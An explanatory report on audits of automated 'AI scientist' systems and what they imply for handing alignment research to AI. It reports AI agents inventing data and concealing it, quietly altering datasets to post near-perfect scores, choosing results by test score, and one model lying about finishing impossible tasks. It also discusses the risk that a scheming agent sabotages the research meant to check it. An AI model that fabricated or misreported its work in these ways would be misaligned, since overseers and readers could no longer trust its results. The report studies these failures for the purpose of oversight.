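# What audit findings on AI scientists imply for delegating alignment research to AI

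## What are AI scientists, and what is the plan to delegate alignment research to them?

An AI scientist is a system of language-model agents that carries out a research project from the first idea to a written paper. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and an agent is a language model with tools, so that it can search the literature, run code and act on the results. The AI scientists that outside researchers have audited so far mostly did machine-learning research, where experiments run entirely on a computer. The auditors found errors that a reader of the finished paper often cannot see.

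AI developers want AI scientists to take over a growing share of alignment research, which is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and of testing whether they do. Many alignment results are harder to verify than a machine-learning benchmark score, so the audits matter to the plan, though how much depends on the details of both.

### From idea to paper

A person usually starts a project by supplying a topic. An agent searches the literature, drafts several candidate ideas and picks one, often with a second model scoring the candidates for novelty and feasibility. It then plans which datasets and models to use, which existing methods to compare against, what to measure and how many times to repeat each run. Agents write the experiment code, run it, fix crashes and examine the results. Many systems repeat these steps, changing the method until the score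 improves or the budget runs out. Finally, an agent turns the results into a manuscript with figures and references.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company uses agents in its own work, sorts research into six phases drawn up by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. An AI scientist has to do some of each, and a mistake in any phase can end up in the paper.

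Before a research project produces a paper, it produces artifacts, which are the code, logs, raw outputs and plans behind the paper. There are two ways to check the work. Paper-level review means judging the research from the manuscript alone, as journal and conference reviewers mostly do. Artifact-level audit means checking the paper's claims against the artifacts.

Suppose a manuscript reports that a new method raises accuracy from 71% to 78%, averaged over five runs. A paper-level reviewer can ask whether the comparison is fair, whether five runs are enough and whether the conclusion follows. An auditor with the logs might find that the system ran the new method nine times and averaged the best five, which a reviewer could not tell from the manuscript. Human authors can do this too, but reviewers generally trust them not to. It is harder to trust a system that wrote the code, picked the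 runs and wrote the text unsupervised. But an artifact-level audit takes much more work than reading the manuscript, because someone has to go through the code and perhaps run it again.

### Three examples of alignment research

The first example is training a model to deceive less. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. To lower that rate, a researcher collects or generates training examples, trains the model on them, measures the rate again, and checks that the model has not become worse at other things. This is close to ordinary machine learning, and researchers at Anthropic have already given AI agents the job of fixing deception and other faults, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

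To test whether a model behaves honestly, a researcher builds situations in which the model would benefit from lying and observes what it does. The results cover only those situations, so a model that tells the truth in them may still lie elsewhere, particularly if it can recognize a test.

The third example is an argument that a good result on today's model will also hold for a stronger one. Researchers have to work from proxies, because they cannot simply put the stronger model somewhere it could do serious harm and watch. A proxy is something measurable, such as a benchmark score, that stands in for a property nobody can measure directly. Researchers then have to argue how strong the evidence from these proxies is.

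Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, an idea they borrow from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree about them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Writing good prose is fuzzy, but human readers are decent judges of it, so a developer can still train a model on their feedback.

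Bowkis and colleagues call the troublesome tasks "hard to supervise". These are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their example from alignment is deciding how relevant an experiment on a "model organism" is to whether a future model is scheming. A model organism is roughly a model that researchers have given a fault in order to study it, and scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Their historical example of flawed judgment is the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, without supporting evidence. Experiments eventually led physicists to abandon the idea.

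The three examples do not map neatly onto the three kinds of task. Arguing that a result will carry over to a stronger model is hard to supervise at almost every step. Training a model to deceive less looks crisp because there is a score, but somebody still has to decide what counts as deception and whether the score tracks it. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about automated red teaming, in which agents hunt for situations where a model misbehaves. The agent has to make several choices that nobody's list of assignments would show as fuzzy tasks: which behaviors to look for, how to build the environment, how to read a given transcript and how to present the results.

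Research on making models more capable has less of this problem. Developers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers need to know before they deploy a model whether it will take misaligned actions once deployed.

### The plan, step by step

Bowkis and colleagues sketch the delegation plan as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last:

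1. Developers build Agent 0, which can do empirical alignment work such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests, and they confirm that it is not scheming.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work alongside human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent 1.
3. The people and agents combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence).
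4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the workforce that aligns and assesses Agent 2.
5. The cycle repeats, with Agent N helping to align and assess Agent N+1, and people delegate a larger share of the research each time.

The hope is that if each step up in capability is small, Agent N will be able to do the research needed to align Agent N+1. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research itself, the assessors must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

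Each step in this plan depends on the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each assessment accurately puts the chance that the next agent is not scheming at 98%, given that its predecessors were not. After ten rounds, the chance that no agent in the chain is scheming is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. If the assessments are wrong, the chance could be lower. If Agent 0 is scheming after all, it could sabotage the research that follows, but Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside. They are worried about honest mistakes that nobody notices, which could make the plan fail even if every agent means well.

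The division of labor changes as the plan progresses. Early on, agents improve models against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor outputs, while people set the targets and put together the safety assessment. People still make most of the important judgments, such as whether a result generalizes beyond the experiment. Later, agents propose the research directions and metrics, and increasingly write the safety assessments too. People then evaluate the results and allocate resources, a role Bowkis and colleagues compare to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. A funder typically sees only what the grantee hands in, so it matters a great deal whether the check is a paper-level review or an artifact-level audit.

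### Who proposed it, and what people would still check

Bowkis and colleagues say they base their sketch on three earlier proposals, by Leike in 2022, Joshua Clymer in 2025, and Carlsmith (2025) in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Leike, then at OpenAI, called his goal a minimum viable product (MVP) for alignment, a term from product development. The AI would need to be aligned enough, and good enough at research, to help align its successors, but it would not need to solve alignment for all time.

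In July 2023 the idea became company policy. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist at the time, announced a team whose goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. They listed three things the team would need to do:

- develop a training method that scales, partly by having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems;
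- validate the resulting model, by automating the search for bad behavior and for problems in its internal workings;
- stress-test the whole pipeline, by training misaligned models on purpose and confirming that the techniques catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years.

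Carlsmith defines an alignment MVP as AI labor that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, which is a higher bar than the name suggests. He argues for aiming at it partly because humans will run out of time if AI speeds up the work of making AI more capable while safety work has to wait for a small number of slow humans.

He also argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far smarter than any human). So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP, and then they would have help with the rest. That seems right, but people would still have to recognize that they had built an MVP. Carlsmith spends much of the essay on that problem, and is more hopeful about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs than about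 research they can only think through.

With an alignment MVP, people could still evaluate automated research as it comes out and step in only when they spot a problem. Carlsmith distinguishes an MVP from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Clymer goes further and asks how developers might safely "pass the buck" to AI, by which he means replacing human safety researchers, including himself.

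The online essay *Automation collapse* treats AI safety as the search for an algorithm that takes in data and produces safe, highly capable AI systems. It distinguishes three levels of automation by how much people still check, and mentions a fourth.

| Level | Who develops the algorithm | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People write the overall scheme and AI fills in details | The scheme, and that the AI's details cannot compromise it |
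| 2 | AI, perhaps from a rough human idea | Test results from the systems that the algorithm produces |
| 3 | AI | The algorithm and the reasoning behind it, as well as the test results |
| 4 | AI | Nothing, because people trust the AI to know when it is right |

The essay's main argument is that level 2 saves less human work than it seems to. Level 2 is tempting because people only have to check whether the resulting model passes its tests, without understanding what the AI invented. But to rely on the tests, they need a good reason to believe that the research agent, research environment and tests would together catch an unsafe model. Once they write that reason down, they have in effect a human-written safety scheme with AI-supplied details, which is level 1 again (hence "collapse"). That isn't necessarily bad, since the automation may still speed things up a lot, but the scheme deserves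 the same scrutiny as any other that people write.

People can avoid the collapse by checking the AI's own algorithms, experiments and arguments. This is level 3, and the later stage of the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* ends up at roughly the same level. The audits of AI scientists are most relevant here, because an auditor who compares an AI-written paper with its code and logs is already doing a version of this checking, in a field where the answers are easier to find.

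### How far delegation has gone

The laboratories' published figures mostly cover AI research and development in general. It is much less clear how much of their alignment research is now done by agents.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says this system could also do alignment research. OpenAI had hoped that its 2023 team would solve the alignment problem with such a researcher's help within four years, by July 2027. The new target for building the researcher is about eight months after that date.

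The intern needs a fair amount of supervision. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist published a post calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

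Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure is for August 2026 and needs some caution because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. "Leads" also overstates Claude's role, since none of the rated work was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

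In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of job. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

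OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

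In the November report, OpenAI's researchers on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both recent models, according to Infobae. By then, some of their colleagues in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, had begun to describe ideas that they developed in conversation with an agent. The report also shows that the human workweeks OpenAI documented on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers moving over from other areas.

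The best outside look at this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Anthropic invited to examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to a November 5 reply by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, without listing which, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which makes METR's work harder for others to check. Outsiders can read the conclusions but not all the underlying data, much like a reviewer who sees only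 the paper.

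## What errors have audits of AI scientists found, and how often?

FARS (Fully Automated Research System), an AI scientist developed at Analemma, is easier for outsiders to examine than the laboratories' internal agents because its developers published its artifacts as well as its papers. In its first public run, it wrote 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that volunteers checked 140 of those papers against the code, logs and raw outputs, and flagged integrity problems in 39 of them (27.9%).

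That percentage covers some kinds of error much better than others. It helps to sort the errors that auditors have found into three classes:

- In a mismatch, the paper disagrees with the artifacts behind it. For example, the paper describes one model and the code runs another.
- In a fault of design or selection, the paper may report accurately what the system did, but what it did was a poor test of the claim. Perhaps the datasets were too easy, or the system tried many methods and kept whichever happened to score best.
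- In a fault of interpretation, the experiment is sound as far as it goes, but the conclusion does not follow from it.

One error can belong to two classes. The imaginary system from earlier ran its new method nine times and averaged the best five. This is a selection fault, and also a mismatch if the paper claims there were only five runs.

### The FARS audit

FARS starts from a list of nine research topics but can choose others. It found the topics of 94 papers itself, including 13 on AI safety and alignment. Each project tests a single hypothesis and follows the usual steps from idea to paper, with some extra checks. A separate agent must approve each experiment's plan. Before drafting, an analysis agent links each central claim to the experiments that support it, and during revision the system checks the paper's numbers against the saved outputs. The errors in the finished papers therefore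 remained after several automated checks.

Analemma recruited reviewers through an open call on social media and picked 88 of 583 applicants, mostly PhD students, all with reviewing experience. Fifty-five turned in at least one review. They chose papers that suited their interests, with at most three reviewers per paper, and produced 282 valid reviews. The review form followed the one used at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It also required reviewers to check each manuscript against its artifacts for eight types of failure, and to separate integrity violations (deception, or claims that the artifacts contradict) from ordinary weaknesses.

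The ordinary scores averaged 3.17 on a ten-point scale where 6 means acceptance, and nobody gave more than a 6. Reviewers raised integrity flags in 43.5% of the reviews that gave a 0, but in only 2.0% of those that gave a 6. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that papers with integrity problems tend to look bad in other ways too. But reviewers probably lower a paper's score when they find a fabricated result, so the integrity problems themselves may explain some of the low scores.

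Of the 282 reviews, 47 (16.7%) recorded a formal violation, and those 47 covered the 39 flagged papers. Many more reviews described a failure without calling it a violation. Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the written comments, and it found at least one of the eight failures in 124 reviews (44.0%).

| Failure | What it covers | Reviews that mention it | Of those, reviews with a formal flag | Class |
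|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty experimental design | Leaked test data, unequal comparisons, hidden unfavorable runs | 64 (22.7%) | 22 | Design or selection |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 (13.1%) | 19 | Mismatch |
| Faulty language or reasoning | Confident errors, stacked hedges, a story in place of evidence | 31 (11.0%) | 4 | Interpretation |
| Invented methods or baselines | Methods that do not exist, or that differ from the code | 22 (7.8%) | 20 | Mismatch |
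| Fabricated results | Numbers that contradict the logs or have no source in them | 21 (7.4%) | 16 | Mismatch |
| Invented citations | References that do not exist or do not support the claim | 16 (5.7%) | 13 | Mismatch, with the literature |
| Mathematical or logical errors | Flawed derivations, circular arguments | 7 (2.5%) | 3 | Interpretation |
| False novelty | Known results that the paper presents as new | 5 (1.8%) | 1 | Interpretation |

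The classes in the last column do not come from Tang and colleagues, and some fit only loosely. One review can appear in several rows, and its flag may be for a different failure from the one in the row.

Even so, 68 of the 96 mentions in the mismatch rows (71%) come from reviews with a formal flag, compared with 22 of 64 (34%) for design and selection and 8 of 43 (19%) for interpretation. We would expect this pattern if reviewers followed their instructions, which reserved the flag for deception and contradictions. But it means that the 27.9% is mainly a rate of mismatches.

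Weak experimental design was far more common. Reviewers criticized the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, most often because FARS had tested its idea on too few datasets or settings. In 17.7% of reviews, they complained that FARS had overinterpreted its results. Many of these complaints would apply to any short paper, and FARS writes short papers on purpose, but Tang and colleagues concede that a number of the papers fail to support even their one central claim.

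These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. The developers of FARS ran the audit, and two of the six developers also appear on the list of reviewers. The reviewers were volunteers who picked their own papers, and in 74.5% of reviews they reported using a language model, mostly for polishing and summarizing. Tang and colleagues did not plant known errors to see how many the reviewers would catch, so nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed or how often they flagged something that was correct.

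The count also depends on how many people reviewed each paper, because one reviewer's flag was enough to put a paper among the 39. One of the better papers received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its three reviewers raised concerns about its artifacts. Forty-five of the papers had a single reviewer. More reviewers could have raised the total but not lowered it.

### When the paper and the artifacts disagree

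Some early AI scientists produced papers with faults that a casual reader could spot. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested Sakana AI's first AI Scientist on reducing the energy use of recommender systems. Five of the twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers, and there was placeholder text where a conclusion should have been. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, put the number of manuscripts with incorrect or invented results at four out of seven. Beel and colleagues compared the output to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They ran the system on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so its crash rate is now mostly of historical interest.

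In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found a less visible kind of mismatch while testing AI scientists for four suspected faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only the metric that looks good, and using test scores to pick which results to report. They made up a task that no language model could have memorized, in which a hidden rule decides whether to accept or reject a string of colored shapes. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. They gave the task to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's The AI Scientist v2.

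To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. A method that had learned the hidden rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had looked at the test labels. Neither system did so in any of its 20 runs.

But The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97% in another. In those four runs, and in a fifth with a less suspicious score, it had cut down the dataset or invented a new one. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run and invented a dataset in another, to speed up training or prototyping, according to its logs. Neither of those two Agent Laboratory papers disclosed the change, and papers by The AI Scientist v2 sometimes left it out too, so readers would have no reason to think the scores came from different data. An automated auditor was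 much better at spotting the four faults when it had the logs and code as well as the paper, as Luo and colleagues also found.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested whether pressure to finish a task leads agents to invent data without disclosing it. In each of its 33 scenarios, nobody could complete the assignment honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. Seven language models each attempted every scenario, for 231 runs. The models had basic tools for writing code and reports, but not the planning and review stages of a full AI scientist.

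In one scenario, the agent had to analyze sensor readings from industrial machines, but the data file contained only column headings. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows. It gave average values for vibration and temperature, named four machines that were not in the file, and drew up a maintenance schedule for them.

Yang and colleagues ran each of the three missing-data scenarios three times with each model, for 63 runs in total. The agents filled the gap with synthetic data in 36 runs (57.1%) and hid this in 13 (20.6%). The instructions in these runs forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. When Yang and colleagues removed that pressure, the agents made up data almost as often (35 of 63 runs) but hid it in only 2 runs. Yang and colleagues also write that every model made up data in all three scenarios, but their counts contradict this.

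Across all 33 scenarios, 34.2% of runs had integrity problems. The annotators found misconduct in 36 runs (15.6%). In the other runs with problems, the agent did poor or incomplete work. Yang and colleagues labeled the runs themselves and did not measure how well the annotators agreed.

More capable agents do not necessarily hide or invent data. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, then read the code and the raw model calls. They found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had written a script to reproduce every result. Both papers the agents produced were still clear rejections, mostly because of problems with design and interpretation.

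### Faults of design and selection

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit a method to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version works on examples that weren't used to choose it. If they choose by test score instead, some of the winner's score will be luck. Suppose ten methods are all truly 70% accurate and a researcher tries each on 1,000 test examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72% on average, and the paper will report a two-point gain that does not exist.

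Luo and colleagues tested whether AI scientists choose results this way. For each of 20 research projects, they took five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They showed these to the part of the system that selects a candidate. Then they inverted the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates as before.

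| Candidate chosen (200 trials per condition) | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. Agent Laboratory shifted the same way, but less. The experiment shows that both systems rely on test scores, but not how much their papers overstate results because of it, since the scores rarely conflict this sharply in a real project. The fault is in the systems' design, because the part that picks the winner can see the test results. Hiding those results from it would probably help more than using a more honest model.

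The other two tests found more careless choices than self-serving ones. Luo and colleagues gave each system a list of 20 versions of the task, which ranged from very easy to very hard and had meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list, whatever they were, in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a selection. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest fifth when the list included the best previous score on each version. Without those scores the share was 18.0%, close to the 20% expected by chance. It had apparently picked versions with high previous scores, which were the easy ones.

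To test for cherry-picked metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally good measures of accuracy and added errors to the data that made results look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently reported the more flattering measure. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape-based measure whenever the instructions listed it first, even when it was less flattering. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead. Yang and colleagues also found no problems in the 42 runs where agents could peek at test data or cherry-pick metrics. Models seem to have learned the well-known rules against these practices, although the selection test shows that the design of the system can introduce the same bias.

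The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a computing budget. They worked on two research questions. One was how personas in language models are structured and controlled, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was given before. Researchers from the two original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

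The agents did all the engineering. They debugged crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and proposed hypotheses close to the original authors' starting ones. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and gave up on the ambitious hypotheses within ten hours. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticized the design, the agents mostly added caveats and kept going.

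Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the research questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found nearly all the same faults. Because the agents documented their experiments accurately, someone who only checked the papers against the artifacts would have found little wrong. It took people who had spent months on the same questions to explain why the experiments did not answer them.

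### Faults of interpretation

One of those graders, Viet Nguyen, objected to the conclusion of the paper on tables. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap". The negative results may have been accurate, but the agent had not tried enough signals to rule out the rest.

Some of Yang and colleagues' scenarios are cleaner examples because the researchers knew in advance which conclusion the data could not support. In one, a retailer sets its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales. High sales therefore lead to more advertising, so simply comparing the two makes advertising look more effective than it is. Gemini wrote a comment in its code suggesting a method to handle this, but then used a simpler one and reported a return on advertising of about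 1,099%.

In another scenario, the measured speed of a flame jumps at a certain pressure, though a real jump is physically impossible. The model Kimi noticed the jump, split the data there and announced two kinds of combustion. It gave four possible explanations, none of which was a faulty measurement.

In both cases the agent had information that gave it reason to doubt the result, but left it out of the conclusion. Rerunning the analysis would produce the same numbers, so it would not reveal the problem. Searching for disclaimers would not have helped much either, because agents often listed limitations in one part of a report without changing the main findings.

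### Why there is no single error rate

FARS had 39 flagged papers out of 140, and *SciIntegrity-Bench* had about 79 problem runs out of 231 (34.2%). Pooling them into a single rate of roughly 32% would be meaningless because the tasks and criteria differed. *SciIntegrity-Bench* used assignments that were impossible to complete honestly, while FARS picked its own projects and screened them for feasibility. FARS papers were flagged for deception and contradictions, but the *SciIntegrity-Bench* figure also counts honest work of poor quality. The 49% from the selection test is even less comparable because it is the share of trials in which one component made a bad choice after researchers had tampered with the scores.

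Even the two headline figures from FARS have different units, because 27.9% is a share of papers and 44.0% is a share of reviews. The systems also used different models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8. FARS is the most relevant of these studies to how often an AI scientist goes wrong when it chooses its own work, but it covers only one system.

It would help to know how often human researchers make the same errors. Tang and colleagues write that their audit found failures that distinguish AI-generated papers from human-written ones, but their reviewers did not audit any human-written papers, so the study cannot show that. People's papers do have some of these problems. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by the company GPTZero of 100 fabricated citations at NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. We cannot calculate a rate from this without knowing how many papers GPTZero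 searched, and the papers' authors may well have had help from a language model.

Disagreement among reviewers of human papers is better documented. In 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again, according to Kirgis and colleagues. Tang and colleagues use such figures to argue that the disagreement among their reviewers was normal. That seems fair, but it concerns the reliability of reviewers' scores, not the number of errors in the papers.

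A proper comparison would give the same reviewers a mixture of human and AI papers, all with complete artifacts, without telling them which was which. This would show whether delegating research to AI makes errors more common, but it would be difficult to arrange because human researchers seldom keep a complete record of the runs they abandoned. Even if the error rates were equal, the volume of papers would still differ, since FARS wrote its 166 papers in about 17 days.

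## How many of these errors does a reader of the paper miss?

Most people who read a scientific paper never open its code or logs. To measure what they miss when the author is an AI scientist, Luo and colleagues had a language model audit research projects for flaws, once from the paper alone and once from the paper with the complete logs and code. Half the projects were flawed, so guessing would be right about half the time. The language model was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

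### The detection experiment

The projects came from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The auditor looked for five faults. The researchers had suspected four of them from the start: easy benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test score. They added the fifth, which they called dataset fabrication, because they had found undisclosed dataset changes in both systems.

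Easy benchmarks and selection by test score occurred naturally. The researchers had to plant leaked test data and misused metrics in otherwise normal projects by changing the code, intermediate results or evaluation records. Some cases of dataset fabrication were natural and others were planted.

Unlike an ordinary reader, the auditor received the original task description and a set of detection rules for each fault, even when it saw only the paper. Luo and colleagues call the auditor a "rule-guided forensic prompting framework" and warn that it may not work on faults nobody wrote rules for.

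An earlier version of the experiment covered four faults, with 200 projects for each, and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor. The published version adds dataset fabrication and has higher accuracy in both conditions. It also seems to use fewer projects, since its overall significance test has a sample of 200.

Accuracy mixes two kinds of mistake, so it helps to separate them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound projects that it flags wrongly. For the published version, we can work out both from the accuracy A and the F1 score F, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. When half the projects are flawed:

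- TPR = F(1 − A) / (1 − F)
- FPR = TPR + 1 − 2A

The F1 score was 0.42 with the paper alone and 0.81 with the logs and code. Rates calculated from these scores are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

| Version | What the auditor saw | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Earlier | Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |
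| Published | Paper alone | 53.7% | about 34% | about 26% |
| Published | Paper, logs and code | 81.5% | about 79% | about 16% |

On the published figures, the auditor missed about two thirds of the flawed projects when it saw only the paper, and about a fifth when it saw everything. With only the paper, it also flagged about a quarter of the sound projects, so it was only slightly more likely to flag a flawed project than a sound one.

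### What it means when a paper passes

Suppose an AI scientist writes 1,000 papers and 280 of them are flawed. The 28% is only illustrative. It is close to the share of FARS papers with an integrity flag, but those flags were mostly for mismatches, while this auditor looked mainly for faults of design and selection. With the published rates, the auditor would sort the papers like this:

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
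|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers that it flags | 95 | 221 |
| Flawed papers that pass | 185 | 59 |
| Sound papers that it flags | 187 | 115 |
| Sound papers that pass | 533 | 605 |
| Share of passing papers that are flawed | 26% | 9% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 66% | 34% |

A randomly chosen paper has a 28% chance of being flawed before the paper-level review and a 26% chance after passing it, so a pass is almost no evidence that the paper is sound. An artifact-level audit is much more informative, though about one in eleven papers that pass it is still flawed.

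The earlier version's rates give similar results. About 27% of the papers that pass a paper-level review would still be flawed, compared with 11% of those that pass an audit with the artifacts. Half of that audit's flags would be false alarms.

The result does not depend much on the 28% base rate. Passing a review multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR), which is about 0.89 when the reviewer sees only the paper and 0.25 when the reviewer also sees the logs and code. A factor of 0.89 barely changes the odds, whatever they were before the review. The proportion of flags that are false alarms depends more on the base rate. If only 10% of the papers were flawed, about 65% of the flags from the artifact-level audit would be wrong, because there would be more sound papers to flag by mistake.

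The auditor has separate rules for each fault, so ruling out all five would take five checks on every paper. If each check wrongly flags 16% of sound papers and the mistakes are independent, 58% of sound papers would receive at least one false alarm. The mistakes probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but a person would still have many flags to investigate.

### Why the manuscript hides the fault

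The earlier version of the experiment has separate rates for each fault. In each cell below, the first number is the share of flawed projects that the auditor flagged, and the second is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% / 52% | 87% / 42% |
| Leaked test data | 47% / 56% | 83% / 22% |
| Misused metrics | 42% / 44% | 76% / 29% |
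| Selection by test score | 32% / 25% | 67% / 27% |

Discarded runs appear in the logs but not in the manuscript. Even with the logs, the auditor missed a third of the cases of selection by test score, perhaps because it had to notice an omission somewhere in a long record.

An undisclosed change of dataset is just as hard to see. The researchers could tell that The AI Scientist v2's 100% scores were suspicious because they had flipped some of the labels themselves. A reader who did not know that would think the scores came from a very good new method.

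A patient reader could find some of the mismatches without the artifacts. Of the 96 mentions of mismatches in the FARS reviews, 53 were about inconsistent numbers within the paper or invented citations, which a reader could find by comparing the abstract with the tables and looking up the references. The other 43 were about invented methods and fabricated results, which a reader would usually need the artifacts to find. Tang and colleagues write that their audit of FARS exposed problems that ordinary peer review cannot, but that seems too strong for the inconsistent numbers and invented citations.

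A reader can at least see which benchmark a paper uses, and a poor choice of benchmark was the fault that the auditor flagged most often from the paper alone. But the auditor also flagged about half of the sound projects for this fault. Giving it the logs and code only lowered that share to 42%, probably because they don't show whether a benchmark is too easy for the claim.

The experiment did not include faults of interpretation. In principle these are the easiest for a reader to catch, since the results and the conclusion are both in the paper, but the reader has to know the subject well enough to see that the conclusion does not follow from the results. Artifacts can still help a little. In the advertising example from *SciIntegrity-Bench*, the agent's code contained a comment suggesting a better method than the one the agent used.

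The figures for leaked test data may understate how often a reader of the paper would notice this fault. In the earlier version, the researchers planted it by changing the code so that the training data included the test data, then changing the logs to match. If they left the papers unchanged, the auditor had nothing to find in them and could only perform near chance. Real leakage usually raises the test score, which might make a reader suspicious.

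### Automated and human scores for the same papers

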